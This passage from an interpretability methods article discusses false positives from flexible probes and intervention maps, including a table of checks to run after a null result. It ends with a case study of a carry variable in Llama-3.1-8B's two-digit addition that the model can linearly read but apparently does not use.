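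Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the activation, then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made a singular subject's gender appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" led to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" led to "are". English has no such rule, so a competent model would not follow one.

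These illusions are closely related to the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but neither direction has to be dormant, since the model may use both for separate purposes. An investigator can't simply reject every map with different reading and writing vectors, because a real feature can also need two different vectors.

### Charging for complexity and testing on new inputs

The other reply is to allow nonlinear maps but weigh their accuracy against their complexity. An investigator can try a rotation, then nonlinear maps with one, two, four and eight layers, and plot the accuracy of each for the trained network and a randomly initialised copy. A one-layer map that works only on the trained network is better evidence than an eight-layer map that works on both. Such a plot would also show the pattern in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments, where simpler maps became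 sufficient as training progressed.

Researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. They had the same argument about probes and never settled it, despite proposing remedies such as control tasks and description length. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions if there is good reason to think that the feature is linear. Otherwise, they see no way to avoid the trade-off.

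Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. They accept that an unrestricted map gives real control over the network and that this counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But such a map may lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find the map. A lookup table fails this test, as the nonlinear maps did with new names, while a map that matches how the network works is more likely to pass.

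The test on new inputs seems the most useful of the three, because it works for both linear and nonlinear maps and doesn't need a measure of complexity. The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, with new names, subjects or wordings. A random split of the same sentences would not have exposed the problem with the nonlinear maps.

### An order of checks

After a null result, it makes sense to start with the checks that rely least on a flexible probe or map, because the more flexible the method, the less we learn about the model when it succeeds. In the Othello network, for example, a nonlinear probe succeeded, but changing the labels was the better fix.

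| Check | If the result improves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: redefine the concept in terms the network would need for its task, and add examples on which rival labels disagree | The concept is linear under the new definition, or the old examples confounded it with something else | The tested definitions don't explain the null result |
| Sample size: plot the held-out score against the number of examples | The original estimate was too noisy | More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help |
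| Layer and token: compute a new direction at each site | The concept is stored elsewhere or changes direction | The mean difference misses the concept at every site tested |
| Refitted probe: train a regularised linear probe on the same activations, or on the ablated ones if the null result came from an ablation | The concept is linearly readable but the first direction missed it, or the ablation left it in place | No linear readout was found, or the ablation removed the linear information at that site |
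| Larger subspace: use several readouts, or DAS with more dimensions | The concept or its effect takes several dimensions | Adding linear dimensions doesn't help |
| Nonlinear probe, with controls and new groups of examples | The information is present, in a nonlinear code or as ingredients | This probe finds no usable information at the tested sites |
| Nonlinear intervention, with a random network and new inputs as controls | The output depends on the concept, though a later layer may be what computes it | The model may not use the concept there, or training may have failed to find the right map |

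A larger subspace helps mainly with interventions and with concepts that have many values. A linear classifier needs only one direction to detect a yes-or-no concept, so if it fails, adding linear dimensions won't help. A useful check before training any map is to replace the whole activation at the site with one from a source input. If the output doesn't change, there is little reason to search for a subspace there.

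Even after a strong result at any stage, researchers still need to test whether the model uses what the method found. What it found may also be only part of a larger mechanism.

### The checks applied to a missing carry

A 2025 interpretability benchmark paper proposed that language models add two-digit numbers as people do on paper, by adding the ones, carrying a one if the sum exceeds 9, and adding the tens. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such problems correctly, but distributed alignment search (DAS) with rotations, a linear method, could not find a carry variable in the model.

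The table's fifth check is to try a more flexible linear map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this using the map with two free coordinates, and they seemed to find the carry. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the coordinate from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. At layer 20, such interventions worked well on held-out problems.

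They then moved activations to points all over the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal cleanly separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving activations along it didn't change the answer. Moving them along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. When they applied the same method to real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs respectively, as they should if the model uses what the map reads.

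Two other results support the same conclusion. The same carry signal could change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one would never do. Removing the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the drop may be real, but it is small for a variable that half the task supposedly depends on. As with any ablation, self-repair or another copy of the carry could have hidden a larger effect.

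The carry is therefore linearly readable from layer 20, but there is no good evidence that the model uses it there. The first check in the table suggests that this may be because Llama writes a number such as 91 as a single token, so it does not have to compute the two digits separately. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds with circular codes of several periods, and a model that adds this way may never need a carry. If so, the original null result was correct, and the more flexible map produced a false positive.
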